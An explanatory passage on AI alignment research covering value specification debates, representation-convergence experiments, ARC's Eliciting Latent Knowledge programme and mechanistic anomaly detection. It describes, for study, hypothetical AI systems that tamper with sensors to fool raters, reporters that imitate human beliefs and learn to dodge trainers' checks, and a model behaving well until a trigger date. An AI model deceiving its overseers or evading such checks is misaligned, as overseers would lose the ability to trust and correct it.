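Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people approve of. He thinks the important distinction is between getting something into an AI's predictions and getting it into its preferences. Even a simple thing would be hard to put into the preferences, and the complexity of human wishes matters because it means that what has to go there is complicated. He compared progress on prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. Barnett answered that he had explicitly denied holding the view Yudkowsky was attacking.

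Another participant tried to restate the disagreement in terms of how long a specification of human values has to be. Yudkowsky's side holds that human values take a great deal of information to specify, so an AI is unlikely to end up with them by chance. Barnett's side can answer that the specification is now one line of code that calls GPT-4 and asks it what is good. Barnett accepted this as a fair summary. A critic objected that a program that dials a random phone number and asks whoever answers is just as short, and nobody thinks it makes alignment easier. Others found the comparison unfair, because a stranger on the phone would lack the context and could never keep up, whereas a language model can be part of the system whose plans it judges.

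MIRI's side gives two further reasons for expecting an AI to learn what humans value more easily than it acquires the right motives. The first is that a false belief tends to cause trouble in many areas at once, so training for competence corrects it, but an AI with the wrong preferences can be just as good at astrophysics. A critic replied that trainers can choose to penalise bad conduct as heavily as factual error. The defender answered with the example of an AI that wants to calculate digits of pi and believes the best way to do that is to produce the diamonds its trainers ask for. Training would reward it exactly as it would reward an AI that wanted diamonds for their own sake. The second reason is that as an AI's world-model improves, human values can be specified more briefly in terms of it, but so can all the goals people don't want it to have. The desired goal needs to be simpler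 than its rivals, and a better world-model doesn't guarantee that.

A year later, Barnett thought he had worded the post carelessly but stood by its content. The main evidence in his restatement is that language models usually carry out instructions as their users intend, rather than taking them literally with disastrous results, as the AIs in the old thought experiments do.

Most of this argument is about who predicted what, and about motives. Both sides expect a capable AI's world-model to contain human concepts, including evaluative ones, which matters for translation. If they are right, the translation problem could be value-laden, or even values-complete, without anyone having to write those values down.

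But Barnett's function starts from a description in English. In a footnote, he quotes a much more demanding version from Arbital, in which the function takes a purely physical description of the universe and returns its value. GPT-4 could easily judge the sentence "the patient was awake and in pain throughout the operation". But if an AI plans the operation using thousands of unlabelled quantities, someone or something has to translate its prediction into that sentence. If the translation is instead "the patient lay still", the value function will rate the plan as acceptable. Ontology identification was supposed to provide this translation. Combining the planner and the language model in one network might help, since both would draw on the same world-model, but it doesn't guarantee that what the network writes matches what it predicts.

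### Which concepts an AI would share

In 2024 Yudkowsky forecast in more detail where human and AI concepts would agree. He expected the best match for concepts used only to predict the natural world, and wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expected a worse match for concepts about what one can do with things, and the worst for concepts whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own workings, such as "easy to understand". An AI that never experiences effort might have no such concept, and might instead sort problems by which of seven methods solves them. He said human values also depend heavily on the thinker's own workings.

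About a year and a half after the original exchange, Wentworth accepted that an AI wouldn't apply the concept "easy to understand" to itself as people do, but suggested that "easy for a human to understand" might still be a useful concept for any mind that has to predict humans. Another commenter extended the point to values. People talk about the values they wish they lived up to, and this talk affects what they do, so a good predictor has reason to represent those ideals even if nobody lives up to them. Similarly, knowing the right answer to a maths problem helps in predicting students' mistakes.

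Someone objected that there may be no right answer, because human ideals, even one person's, might not form a coherent whole that extends to circumstances very unlike our own. In a more everyday example from the discussion, a couple has had a Catholic annulment and a legal divorce. A priest may say they were never married, while their neighbours say they were but no longer are. A language model can learn both usages and predict who will say what. But a translator asked whether the couple had been married would still have to choose one usage, and knowing more about the couple wouldn't settle which. Learning from human text can therefore give an AI many people's concepts without settling whose it should use.

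### Tests of convergence between networks

If the world's structure pushes learners towards the same concepts, networks trained on different kinds of data should develop similar representations. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on a shared representation of reality as they grow and learn from more data, whether that data is text, images or sound. The name refers to Plato's prisoners, who see only shadows of real things on the wall of a cave.

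Huh and colleagues' main test used 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. An image network turns each picture into a vector (a list of numbers that places it in a space), and a language model does the same for each caption. For each item *i*, the researchers find the *k* nearest neighbours in both spaces, N_a(i) and N_b(i), and calculate the share that the two lists have in common:

s_i = |N_a(i) ∩ N_b(i)| / k

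The alignment score is the average over all items. With *k* = 10, more capable language models scored higher, although nobody had trained them to match the image network.

With so few pictures, however, each one may have few possible neighbours. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with up to 15 million images and captions. For one pair of networks, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008, meaning that the two lists of ten shared between one and two items on average in the small collection and less than a tenth of an item in the large one. A natural explanation is that, given a photograph of a car, the image network can now find other cars in the same pose, while the language model finds captions about the same make of car. Both choices are reasonable, but they don't overlap. Pairs of networks trained on the same kind of data did not show this drop.

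The remaining agreement is still well above chance. If *k* rises in proportion to the collection, so that each list contains the nearest 1 per cent of items, the score stays about the same. Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and text networks agree about broad categories but arrange the items within a category differently. They also conclude that neither stronger language models nor richer captions remove the difference.

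Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found a different flaw in the earlier evidence. Several popular measures of similarity give high scores to networks that have nothing to do with each other. Suppose two networks represent *n* items with vectors of length d_x and d_y, and that the entries are independent with mean zero and variance one. A common ingredient of these measures, the squared size of the table of covariances between the two sets of vectors, should then be zero if independence meant no apparent relationship. Its expected value is in fact

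d_x d_y / (n − 1)

so wider networks look more alike when *n* stays fixed. Depth has a similar effect. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. With 24 layers in one and 32 in the other, that is the best of 768 attempts, and some of them will look good by luck.

To correct for both effects, they repeatedly shuffled the pairing between the two sets of items and recorded the resulting scores, including the best-of-all-layers score where researchers had reported one. They counted a real score only to the extent that it exceeded what shuffled data normally produce. After this correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. Networks still matched to a significant degree in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were.

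Koepke and colleagues suspect that this surviving agreement is the same coarse agreement they found, because the ten nearest of about a thousand items reveal little more than broad categories. Other recent results are more favourable to convergence. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), which also corrects its scores by shuffling, reports that relational structure converges at both local and global scales. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that better language models still align better with image networks, as long as the captions are clean and informative, whereas Koepke and colleagues found that the trend levels off. It also finds, as they did, that alignment between image and text networks remains far lower than between networks of the same kind.

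The missing fine detail matters more for translation than the shared broad categories. Almost any network would put photographs of contented people and of people pretending to be contented in the same broad category. The earlier cases that separated a right translation from a wrong one, such as the patient who is paralysed but awake, all depended on distinctions within a category. The tests also use ordinary photographs and captions, so they measure agreement only on familiar inputs.

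Koepke and colleagues' failure to find fine-grained agreement isn't decisive either. An image network isn't trained on text, so its differences from a language model may be weak evidence of how a language model differs from the people whose writing it learned from. They also cite work in which networks behave alike although their internal representations differ. Two systems might classify the same cases as real or pretended happiness while representing the distinction differently.

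### Matching concepts without a dictionary

In all the tests above, the researcher knows in advance which picture goes with which caption. A harder test is to recover the pairing from the geometry of the two spaces alone. Success would be good evidence for value-neutral translation, since the method uses no labels and no information about what anyone wants.

Schnaus and colleagues attempted this with images and text. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), they centre and rescale both sets of vectors, then look for a single rotation or reflection that maps one onto the other. Koepke and colleagues note that the experiments used collections such as CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, which have 100 categories each, and say that such results do not extend to realistic data. In 2025, Jha and colleagues translated between embedding spaces, also using familiar material, with a different method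 that requires a vector translated into the other space and back to return to where it started.

*From Plato to Aristotle* points out that each space must contain enough information to identify the match, a condition that better algorithms can't remove. Suppose two networks each represent four concepts as the corners of a square. Eight rotations and reflections carry a square onto itself, so eight pairings of the concepts fit the geometry perfectly, and at most one is correct. Real concepts are less regularly arranged, so one pairing usually fits better than the rest. But concepts such as "left" and "right", which have nearly mirror-image relations to everything else, could still be hard to tell apart from geometry alone.

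The same work cites a theoretical result that gives some hope on the problem Quine raised. For a broad class of networks trained on prediction, the learned representation is fixed up to an invertible linear map. Roughly, if two such networks make the same predictions, stretching, rotating and mixing the dimensions of one network's internal vectors can turn them into the other's. This limits how good predictors can differ internally. Like the theorem on natural latents, though, the result applies only when the predictions agree, and since the map may mix dimensions, it doesn't identify which direction in the space represents happiness.

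Researchers often use sparse autoencoders to look for such directions. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites another network's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list, in the hope that each feature corresponds to one concept. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained several on the same language model and text, changing only the random numbers used to start training. In one case, with about 131,000 features from a layer of Llama 3 8B, only about 30 per cent appeared in both runs. The language model was the same each time, so the differences came from the method of reading it. A second run might therefore not find a "happiness" feature that the first one found. The result doesn't show that the model lacks a definite concept of happiness, because people can also divide up one body of knowledge in several useful ways.

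Translation can also go the other way, with people learning the AI's concepts. Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero, which had learned by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. They kept concepts that seemed to go beyond human play and showed examples to four leading grandmasters, who then did better on new positions that illustrated the same concepts. Four people are a small sample, and they were tested only on chess, but the experiment suggests that people can learn concepts missing from human ontology. Chess makes this unusually easy to check because the rules determine who has won. If an AI taught people a new concept of health, they could learn to apply it perfectly and still disagree about whether it was what they had wanted from a doctor.

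### When an AI does something other than what people meant

Watching how language models follow instructions does not by itself settle the question, because the same mistake can have different causes. Suppose a company tells an AI agent to fix a fault and to stay within one project, and the agent changes files that belong to another. The agent may have drawn the boundary of "the project" differently from the company, perhaps because the two projects share some code, which would be a failure of translation. It may have drawn the boundary correctly and crossed it because training had rewarded it for fixing faults, which would be Ngo's motivation problem. Or it may have understood the boundary and meant to respect it, but failed to foresee that its command would affect the other files.

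All three agents leave the same changed files behind. A researcher could describe the incident to the model and ask whether the agent broke the instruction. If the model reliably says yes, it probably grasps the boundary as people do, at least in plain descriptions of ordinary cases. But recognising a breach in a written account is easier than recognising one among the quantities that a planner computes, and the model might do the first well and the second badly. A correct answer therefore doesn't prove that the agent knew it was breaking the instruction when it acted.

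Good behaviour is similarly ambiguous. An agent that stays within the project may share the company's concept of it, or it may follow a cruder rule, such as never leaving a certain folder, that has given the same result in every case so far. As with happiness and a cheerful appearance, only a case in which the two differ would show which it is following.

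## The view that factual questions can be separated from value judgements

A company that can't tell whether its agent shares its concept of "the project" might ask the agent, before it acts, which files its plan would change, and then decide for itself whether those changes are acceptable. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research organisation, built a programme on this division of labour so that nobody would first have to write down what people value. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sets out the programme, usually called ELK, and lists the complexity and incoherence of human values among the problems it leaves aside.

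### The SmartVault

Their running example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that an AI operates to protect a diamond. The AI's predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. People rate the predicted footage, and the AI carries out the actions that lead to the highest rating. Many of these sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so the raters must rely almost entirely on the footage. They would give the highest rating to a plan that ends with a convincing fake on the pedestal, or with a picture of the diamond in front of the camera.

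More cameras would help for a while, but ARC did not want to rely on adding sensors as fast as a capable AI finds plans that get round them. It wanted to use information the predictor already has. If the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will go on showing a diamond after a theft, its calculations must reflect the tampering somewhere. A reporter is a component that reads those calculations and answers questions in human terms, such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" If the answer is no, people can reject the plan without understanding how the theft works.

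The reporter learns from a set of examples called the easy set. To create them, people let a weak AI run the vault, so that they can follow everything it does, and then label what happened. They hope that a reporter that gets these cases right will also answer honestly about plans that nobody can follow.

Christiano and colleagues test this hope on a simplified case in which the person and the predictor each reason with a Bayes net, a diagram of variables joined by arrows that show which ones depend on which. Write z for the values of the predictor's variables, v(z) for the footage it forecasts and *a* for the actions. Training could then produce either of two reporters:

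direct translator: answer = A(T(z))

human simulator: answer = A(H(v(z), *a*))

Here T converts the predictor's variables into the person's, H computes what the person would conclude from the footage and the actions, and A reads the answer off the person's variables. Suppose the predictor has a variable for what occupies each point in space. T searches those points for the diamond and returns "in the room", "in a robber's bag" or "out of the country". H uses the footage and the actions instead, so it returns "in the room" after a good enough swap.

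The two reporters give identical answers on the easy set, because people draw the right conclusions about those cases. Training on the labels therefore doesn't favour the translator. It may even favour the simulator, which scores better by copying any mistakes the labellers make. ARC saw several ways to make such mistakes rare, so it concentrated on the case in which the labels are perfect and the two reporters score equally well.

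ARC also assumed that T exists. According to *Prizes for ELK proposals*, both nets reflect some underlying reality, so there is a way to map one to the other. Christiano and colleagues admit they can't say precisely what T should do in general, or even why it should exist. The theorem on natural latents gives conditions under which something like T exists, but they require the person and the AI to make the same predictions. The SmartVault is worth building only if the AI predicts better than the person.

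### The counterexample that survives better data

ARC's method is a game in which a "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter and a "breaker" describes a possible world where that training would produce the wrong reporter. In most of the early proposals, the builder tries to find labels that the human simulator would get wrong.

In one of them, a person runs the vault, tries to fool other people and then labels the result. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator exploits number 9. An observer who checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 sees nothing wrong, so a reporter that simulates the observer gets the case wrong. But a better simulator could check all hundred. It would then match every label the operator can give, but still miss an attack that depends on facts about transistors that no human knows.

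The builder then proposes that AI assistants teach people about transistors and any other concepts they lack. The breaker replies that training a network to predict something may cost much less than training an assistant to explain it. For example, a future AI that predicts how proteins fold might cost a fraction as much as one that could also tell biologists why. ARC wants a method that costs little more than building the unsafe system, because otherwise developers would be tempted to build the unsafe one. With so little extra spending, people's understanding might never catch up with the AI's.

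So the builder proposes letting people use the results of training directly. A search looks for the change to the human's Bayes net that would best predict the footage, and people adopt it. The breaker objects that there may be an ontology mismatch, because the best net for prediction may have no variables for "diamond" or "robber". People who adopted it could predict every pixel and still have no way to label a case as a theft.

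The earlier proposals don't answer this counterexample because they only add to what people know, and they assume that the labellers keep the concepts they use in their labels. Someone with the new net again has a model that predicts very well but doesn't know where in it the diamond is. ARC hoped the right correspondence would be obvious once someone found it, as it might be if aliens gave us the code for a simulation of our world and we watched it run. But nobody could say how people would recognise it, and the training process needs an explicit test.

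Christiano and colleagues worry about a messy mismatch, in which the AI's internal structures don't correspond to any concept people would recognise. They are less worried that the AI will think entirely in terms of quantum fields or strings, which they don't consider likely. They were unsure how much of the remaining difficulty of ELK this mismatch accounts for, and gave 5 per cent and 50 per cent as possibilities. The rest might come from networks that themselves learn or plan.

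None of this implies that the translation requires values. The diamond is in the robber's bag whether or not anyone cares about diamonds. The labels fail because they do not distinguish the reporter that would give the diamond's true location from reporters that would not.

### Penalties on the wrong reporter

When two reporters fit the labels equally well, training may still favour one because it is simpler or faster, and designers can strengthen that preference with a penalty. A penalty on complexity could favour the translator, which only has to specify where each human concept sits in the predictor's net, over the simulator, which has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. However, the translator may eventually become the larger of the two, because it can grow with the predictor while the simulator's size depends only on the human.

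Christiano and colleagues give an example from Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by a few simple rules. The predictor tracks every cell. The people in the example see only how many cells are alive in each block of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, and they think in terms of objects that move, flicker and collide. To find an object, the translator must store its exact pattern, so the translator's size is proportional to the number of cells in the object. The simulator only has to store how objects behave, so its size grows more slowly. If the objects are large enough, the simulator is smaller and the penalty selects it.

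Penalising computation time is more promising, since the translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. But reading a net of 10¹³ variables takes time, and a simulator that copies a person's inferences in the training cases may be quick. Very hard inferences would slow the simulator down, but they favour the translator only if the predictor has solved them. The predictor and the simulator might both fail to decode an encrypted message, for example.

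Another penalty discourages the reporter from reading the last steps of the predictor's calculation, which contain the footage. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that the robber leaves with the diamond, but the simulator needs the footage. However, a careful robber might rig the camera first and steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe that the diamond is safe, although the theft is still undecided. A reporter that has learned to answer as early as possible will then output "safe".

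Designers can also compare answers across many cases. Suppose the SmartVault rarely stops a robber, and an innocent-looking action often leads to tampering. After this action, the predictor gives tampering a 49 per cent chance and a successful defence 1 per cent, so the diamond appears safe about half the time. A person who doesn't know about the action thinks tampering and defence are equally likely, so she splits her belief evenly between them whenever the diamond appears safe. A reporter that simulates her gives each a probability of about 25 per cent overall and almost never reports both, although independent events with those probabilities would coincide about 6 per cent of the time. The translator's answers show no such pattern. This difference could expose the simulator, but a bad reporter can learn which patterns the trainers look for and adjust its answers to avoid them, perhaps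 with less computation than translating takes.

The Alignment Research Center offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for new strategies. Its *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more, because a reporter that simulates a human gives the same answer whenever the footage looks the same. A bad reporter could earn this reward by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories a person would believe.

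ARC rejects a proposal if it fails for even one conceivable predictor, so some of these penalties may still work on the networks people actually train. For practical use, Christiano and colleagues suggest training many reporters with different penalties and rejecting a plan if any of them reports tampering. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that a solution exists that works in the worst case at about 50 per cent. Experiments are needed to find out whether real networks that answer honestly in easy cases also do so in hard ones.

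### Only narrow questions

Christiano and colleagues restrict ELK to questions that already mean something to the person asking and that anyone who knew what had happened would answer the same way. They count a proposal as a failure only if the AI understands the question, has the information to answer it correctly and still gives a clearly wrong answer. For example, swapping the diamond for a fake and running off is clearly theft, but replacing its atoms one at a time over many years is a borderline case that a solution to ELK need not settle.

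Asking about causes avoids many borderline cases. Suppose someone takes a minute to replace a chair piece by piece with parts that look identical. People may disagree about whether it is the same chair, but it is plainly false that it looks the same because nothing has happened to it. Similarly, it may be unclear whether something an AI assembled from scratch is a strawberry, but clearly nobody picked it from a plant. A person can ask for a strawberry with the ordinary history without anyone having to decide how much an artificial one may differ before it stops being a strawberry.

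The same approach can give sensible answers about things that don't exist. Suppose ten people fall ill after a party and their doctor believes in miasma (bad air). If a virus caused the pattern she uses the word to explain, a reporter should answer that miasma was present. If a poisoner targeted people on the guest list, it should answer that there was none. Christiano and colleagues suggest that one would want these answers, but they doubt that the doctor's concept is precise enough to make either one unambiguous.

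They think narrow answers could be enough because people can turn down any plan that makes the questions difficult. If a future is going well, it should not be hard to tell whether the people in it are alive, healthy and happy. If it is hard to tell, something has already gone wrong. Under this policy, an AI never needs to know whether happiness under permanent sedation is happiness, because it never brings that situation about.

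This policy works well for exotic cases but less well for difficult cases that already occur, such as end-of-life care, where every available plan may involve some doubt about what counts as health. In those cases people have to judge, and the AI can only supply the facts. The policy also needs someone or something to notice when a question is no longer clear, and critics argue that noticing this takes values too.

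Some values also go into deciding which facts to ask about. A case counts as a failure only if the AI hides something that matters, and Christiano and colleagues leave "matters" to informal judgement. Suppose tiny machines in a man's brain nudge him to say "7" when someone asks for a random number. ELK is allowed to call this chance, because he has no better explanation of his choice. But if the machines have replaced the part of his brain that remembers the capital of France, ELK should not report that he says "Paris" because he learned it at school. Someone who wanted no machines in his own brain would find the answer about chance unacceptable, although it meets ARC's standard. Christiano and colleagues also separate narrow ELK from the problem of extending a goal to situations that its old concepts don't clearly cover, which they call "the other half" of ontology identification.

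### From narrow answers to a utility function

An AI that plans for the long term needs to compare whole futures, and "Which future is better?" is not a narrow question. In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues sketch a way to answer it by asking only narrow questions. They call this approach indirect normativity, which means specifying what is good through a procedure instead of a description.

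A woman starts by comparing people she might become by tomorrow. In one future the AI locks the door and she has eaten and slept, and in another it leaves the door open and she has missed a meal. She asks narrow questions about each: is that really her, is she safe, has anyone replaced her with an actor? Then she chooses the version she would most trust to make further decisions. That version chooses a successor in the same way, and so on:

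H₀ → H₁ → H₂ → … → Hₙ

The AI rates each action available today by how much it predicts Hₙ would approve. Each person in the chain judges only a short step, but the last person may have had time to learn things that H₀ could not understand, such as whether an alien form of life has moral value. The AI only has to keep people safe, gain enough influence to act for them later and leave the hard decisions open, so it doesn't have to predict what Hₙ will conclude about aliens.

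The construction relies on values at several points. Someone has to choose who H₀ is and accept the outcome of this kind of reflection as the standard. H₀ also needs preferences about her own next day, though these can be as ordinary as wanting dinner. The proposal assumes that people can stay safe and fairly happy while the AI pursues complicated plans, which is mostly a factual matter. It also assumes that they are content for the AI to wait while they work out what they want. This is a value judgement, and someone who thinks delay would be a great loss could reject it.

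Manipulation also brings in values, but less obviously. Suppose a brilliant marketer shows H₀ a ten-second advertisement that leads her, five years later, to devote her life to making paperclips. No narrow question about her day would reveal anything wrong. ARC proposes considering all the advertisements she might have seen. She finds them equally acceptable, and after almost any of the others she would end up thinking the paperclip plan is bad, so the AI should discount the one version of her who likes it.

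But the majority can be wrong. Christiano and colleagues imagine that most changes to the air people breathe would slowly damage their judgement in ways nobody could see. The version of a person who breathes normal air would then be the only sane one, and averaging would discount their view. They therefore add a presumption in favour of conditions like those humans are adapted to. That may be sensible, but it is partly a judgement about which circumstances make a person's conclusions worth following, which can't be derived from facts about diamonds or cameras.

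If all this worked, a solution to narrow ELK would lead to a specification of human values. This would not show that translation is values-complete, because nearly all the information about values would come from the people in the chain. The translation would only tell each of them what had happened to the candidates.

### Asking whether things look good for the usual reason

By late 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had moved almost entirely to a different approach, which Christiano describes in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* and which tries to do without an explicit translation. Researchers collect trusted cases in which the diamond appears safe because it is safe. They then look for an explanation of how the predictor's calculations produce such a specific forecast, in which millions of pixels agree across cameras and over time. When the predictor also forecasts a safe-looking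 diamond for a new plan, they check whether the same explanation accounts for that forecast.

In the trusted cases, the picture stays the same because light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms, whereas after a swap it stays the same because a thief studied the diamond and made a copy. Detecting this difference doesn't require finding a variable for "diamond", so the method might work even on a predictor whose ontology doesn't include diamonds.

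The trusted cases may include a little tampering that nobody noticed, so Christiano adds a margin ε, which is larger than the probability of tampering in the trusted set. A set of mechanisms is "plausibly good" if it accounts for at least 1 − ε of the trusted cases, and a new case passes only if every plausibly good set explains it. Suppose there are 10,000 trusted cases. Nobody touched the diamond in 9,000, a guard stopped a thief in 995, a new alarm scared one off in 4, and someone tampered with the camera in 1. If ε is 0.001, a plausibly good set must account for at least 9,990 cases. A set without tampering still accounts for 9,999, so the method flags any new plan that works by tampering. A set without the guard accounts for only 9,005, which is too few, so plans that rely on the guard pass. But a set without the alarm accounts for 9,996, so the method also flags plans that rely on the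 alarm.

For the method to remain value-neutral, "usual" can only mean "by a mechanism that explains the appearance in the trusted cases". *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* uses this definition and assumes that whatever the AI does on the trusted inputs is normal. People still choose those inputs, but they can check that a diamond is there without judging its worth. However, this definition puts a rare but genuine defence in the same class as sabotage. Someone could add more alarm cases to the trusted set, but they would first have to know that the alarm really keeps the diamond safe, which the method was supposed to determine.

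The problem gets worse when people want something new. A commenter on the Alignment Forum version of Christiano's proposal (paulfchristiano, 2022) gave the example of a new cancer drug. Nobody can ask whether it cures patients for the normal reason, because no earlier patient was cured that way. Christiano answered that the patient should *appear* on camera for the normal reason but need not *remain healthy* for the normal reason. Only the step from health to camera has to be usual, so the step from treatment to health may be new. But anyone who could separate the two steps exactly would already have located health in the AI's model.

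Christiano suggests finding the dividing point with a second sensor. Suppose the diamond sits on a pressure plate. In the trusted cases, the camera and the plate agree because the diamond is there. A new defence passes because it also makes them agree by keeping the diamond there, but a thief has to fool each sensor separately. This is close to the idea of a natural latent, and it has the same weakness when a concept has several plausible counterparts. For example, a patient may look well and tell the nurse he feels well because he is healthy or because he doesn't want to worry anyone.

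Ramana Kumar and Vikrant Varma raised another objection in the comments. The explanation might rest on some alien notion that behaves like the permanence of objects in the trusted cases but differs from it elsewhere, and a clever thief could exploit the difference. Christiano did not think this was possible and asked for a concrete example. He suspected that whenever two clearly different mechanisms produce the same result, an efficient method can tell them apart. For instance, a simple test for prime numbers checks whether xⁿ and x leave the same remainder when divided by n. All primes pass, but a few other numbers, such as 561, also pass by coincidence. A small change to the test distinguishes them from primes. Christiano knew of no counterexample to the general principle, but he had no proof of it. Without a settled definition of "explanation", it is hard to say what would count as a counterexample.

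### The programme in 2025 and 2026

Most of the work has since shifted to that definition. The Alignment Research Center now describes its research as finding formal mechanistic explanations of what neural networks do. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) presented work on estimating the chance of failures too rare to find by sampling, such as an AI that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. His team's experiments used small language models with one to four layers. Outside researchers tested detectors of unusual mechanisms and found none that worked across all models and tasks (*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, 2025).

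One researcher at the Alignment Research Center wrote that the center's theoretical work advanced faster in 2025 than at any time since 2022. Much of the recent research is on estimating a network's average output from its weights as accurately as by running it on many inputs. The center has also launched a public contest with the platform AIcrowd to improve its methods for simple networks with random weights. These networks have learned nothing about the world, so success would be a step towards explaining a predictor but would not yet test whether an explanation can be used to tell a real diamond from a fake.

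*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* doubts that the explanations will cover what matters. With limited resources, the search for them would have to explain any scheming by the AI, even scheming that doesn't affect its performance, while ignoring countless other details that don't affect it either. A commenter who had returned to ARC replied that ARC had much clearer answers to most such questions in 2026 than in 2025. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's returning executive director plans to spend six months mainly on finding mechanistic explanations and using them to detect and correct misalignment.

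The plan has become more explicit about the role of values. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional ingredient and "something to align to" as a separate one. The latter is a mathematically defined function that scores how good the AI's outputs, or perhaps states of the world, are. The function may be slow and impractical to compute, but somebody has to supply it, and an explanation of how a network works does not provide it.

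## The argument that extending a concept to new cases takes values

ARC's division of labour works only if a question still has a clear meaning in the situation the AI is describing. Christiano and colleagues call the facts about a tampered camera straightforward and not "philosophically fraught". In *Robert Miles's Shortform*, a page of brief notes, Miles (2022) worried that an AI's plans may be arbitrarily complex and lead to situations so strange that people's basic concepts stop working.

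People revise their concepts when they meet a sufficiently new situation, and Miles argues that their values affect how they do so. ARC's training data would include answers to questions like "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" but not to "Should we go ahead with this plan?", because ARC wanted to avoid specifying values. So a reporter could learn people's present concepts perfectly and still be unable to predict how people would extend them. Miles concludes that a dataset of factual questions isn't enough to extend human concepts to situations far from those in the data.

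Everything here depends on whether values really affect the revisions. One reason to think so is that people use concepts to make choices. In *What's a good ontology?*, a blog post from 2015, each concept N has a value V(N), and a situation activates it to some degree f(N). Someone evaluates the situation by adding up the products:

Σ V(N) · f(N)

For someone a few yards from a lion, the active concepts include "tan", "lion" and "danger". *What's a good ontology?* (2015) concludes that an ontology is good only relative to someone's values. Charlie Steiner, replying to Miles, saw the same pattern in logical counterfactuals, which are claims about what would follow if some mathematical fact were different. He thought people want them mainly for planning, so a satisfactory definition has to take account of what people want.

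Someone who judges an ontology only by its predictions would reject this standard. The argument is more convincing if prediction alone doesn't determine which revision of a concept to choose, as Alex Flint and colleagues maintain in *Implications of automated ontology identification*. They agree that good concepts follow objective features of the world, because those features help people predict. But they argue that the world has more such features than a finite mind can track, and that people choose among these features according to their goals when they update their concepts.

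Their example is a paragliding event where the distinction between licensed and unlicensed pilots mattered for legal and practical reasons. A very experienced pilot arrived from another country without a local licence. The organisers could have treated him as unlicensed, counted his experience as equivalent to a licence or made a new category for him. Each option fitted the facts, so the organisers had to decide what purpose they wanted the distinction to serve.

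The example supports Miles less than it might seem to. Everyone agreed that the pilot was experienced and lacked a local licence. A reporter that stated both facts would have left the organisers to decide whether to let him fly, which is what ARC intends. The organisers would run into trouble if they asked only whether he was "licensed", meaning safe to send up, and acted on a one-word answer.

People can often avoid this trouble by replacing a concept with more basic ones, but only up to a point. Flint and colleagues mention the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who tried to express all of science and philosophy in terms of precise sensory experience and found it very difficult. An AI that reported everything in its most basic terms would also give people the thousands of unlabelled quantities they wanted it to translate.

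### A procedure that could answer everything

Flint and colleagues make the argument more precise by assuming that someone has solved ontology identification, then looking for consequences that nobody could believe. They start with an objective question Q, which has a "yes" or "no" answer in every case in some set C. C can exclude unclear cases, such as a plan that grinds the diamond to dust and keeps the dust in the vault. They take the easy set E from ARC and add the condition that people can recognise which cases belong to it.

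A decision boundary B is the set of cases to which a reporter answers "yes". It is conservative if every "yes" is correct, even if some "no" answers are wrong. A reporter that always answers "no" is therefore conservative but useless. A boundary is helpful relative to E if it includes at least one case outside E.

An automated ontology identifier takes a predictor and a set of labels from E, and finds a reporter whose boundary is both conservative and helpful. It only has to succeed if the predictor does "useful computation", meaning that some simple function of the predictor's internal steps gives such a boundary. In the SmartVault, the function might output "yes" when two particular neurons are active. Flint and colleagues leave "simple" undefined. If very few functions count as simple, suitable predictors may not exist. Counting almost any function as simple may make them easy to find,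 but it makes the identifier's search much harder.

Let B₀ be the boundary that people can draw within the easy set, and let B₁ be the one the identifier finds. Neither contains a case whose true answer is "no", so their union B₀ ∪ B₁ doesn't either. The union is also larger than B₀, because B₁ is helpful. The new "yes" cases have reliable labels, so people can add them to the easy set and run the identifier again.

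Take six plans for the vault. The diamond stays safe under plans 1, 3 and 4 and disappears under plans 2, 5 and 6, but people can follow only plans 1 and 2. The procedure might go like this:

start: E = {1, 2}, "yes" to {1}

first round: E = {1, 2, 3}, "yes" to {1, 3}

second round: E = {1, 2, 3, 4}, "yes" to {1, 3, 4}

Plan 4 may be far too complicated for any person to follow, yet its label is as reliable as the first two labels. Each round may need a new predictor, perhaps one that uses other sensors or learns to predict the bottom half of each video frame from the top half. The final reporter answers "yes" if any of the reporters found so far does.

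A fixed point is a boundary that another round would leave unchanged. Flint and colleagues claim that a fixed point gives the correct answer in every case in C, provided that one can always find a predictor that does useful computation for any easy set larger than the original and smaller than C. Their proof is that the procedure reaches a fixed point only when no such predictor can be found, which by assumption happens only when the easy set includes all of C.

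### Repairing the proof

The example with six plans exposes a mistake in the proof. After the second round, only plans 5 and 6 remain, and the true answer to both is "no". A conservative boundary can't include either, so no boundary can be both conservative and helpful, and no predictor does useful computation. The procedure stops with four of the six cases in its easy set. Its answers are all correct, since it says "no" to plans 5 and 6 by default, but the proof doesn't cover this outcome because its assumption is false here. The same thing happens whenever only "no" cases are left outside the easy set.

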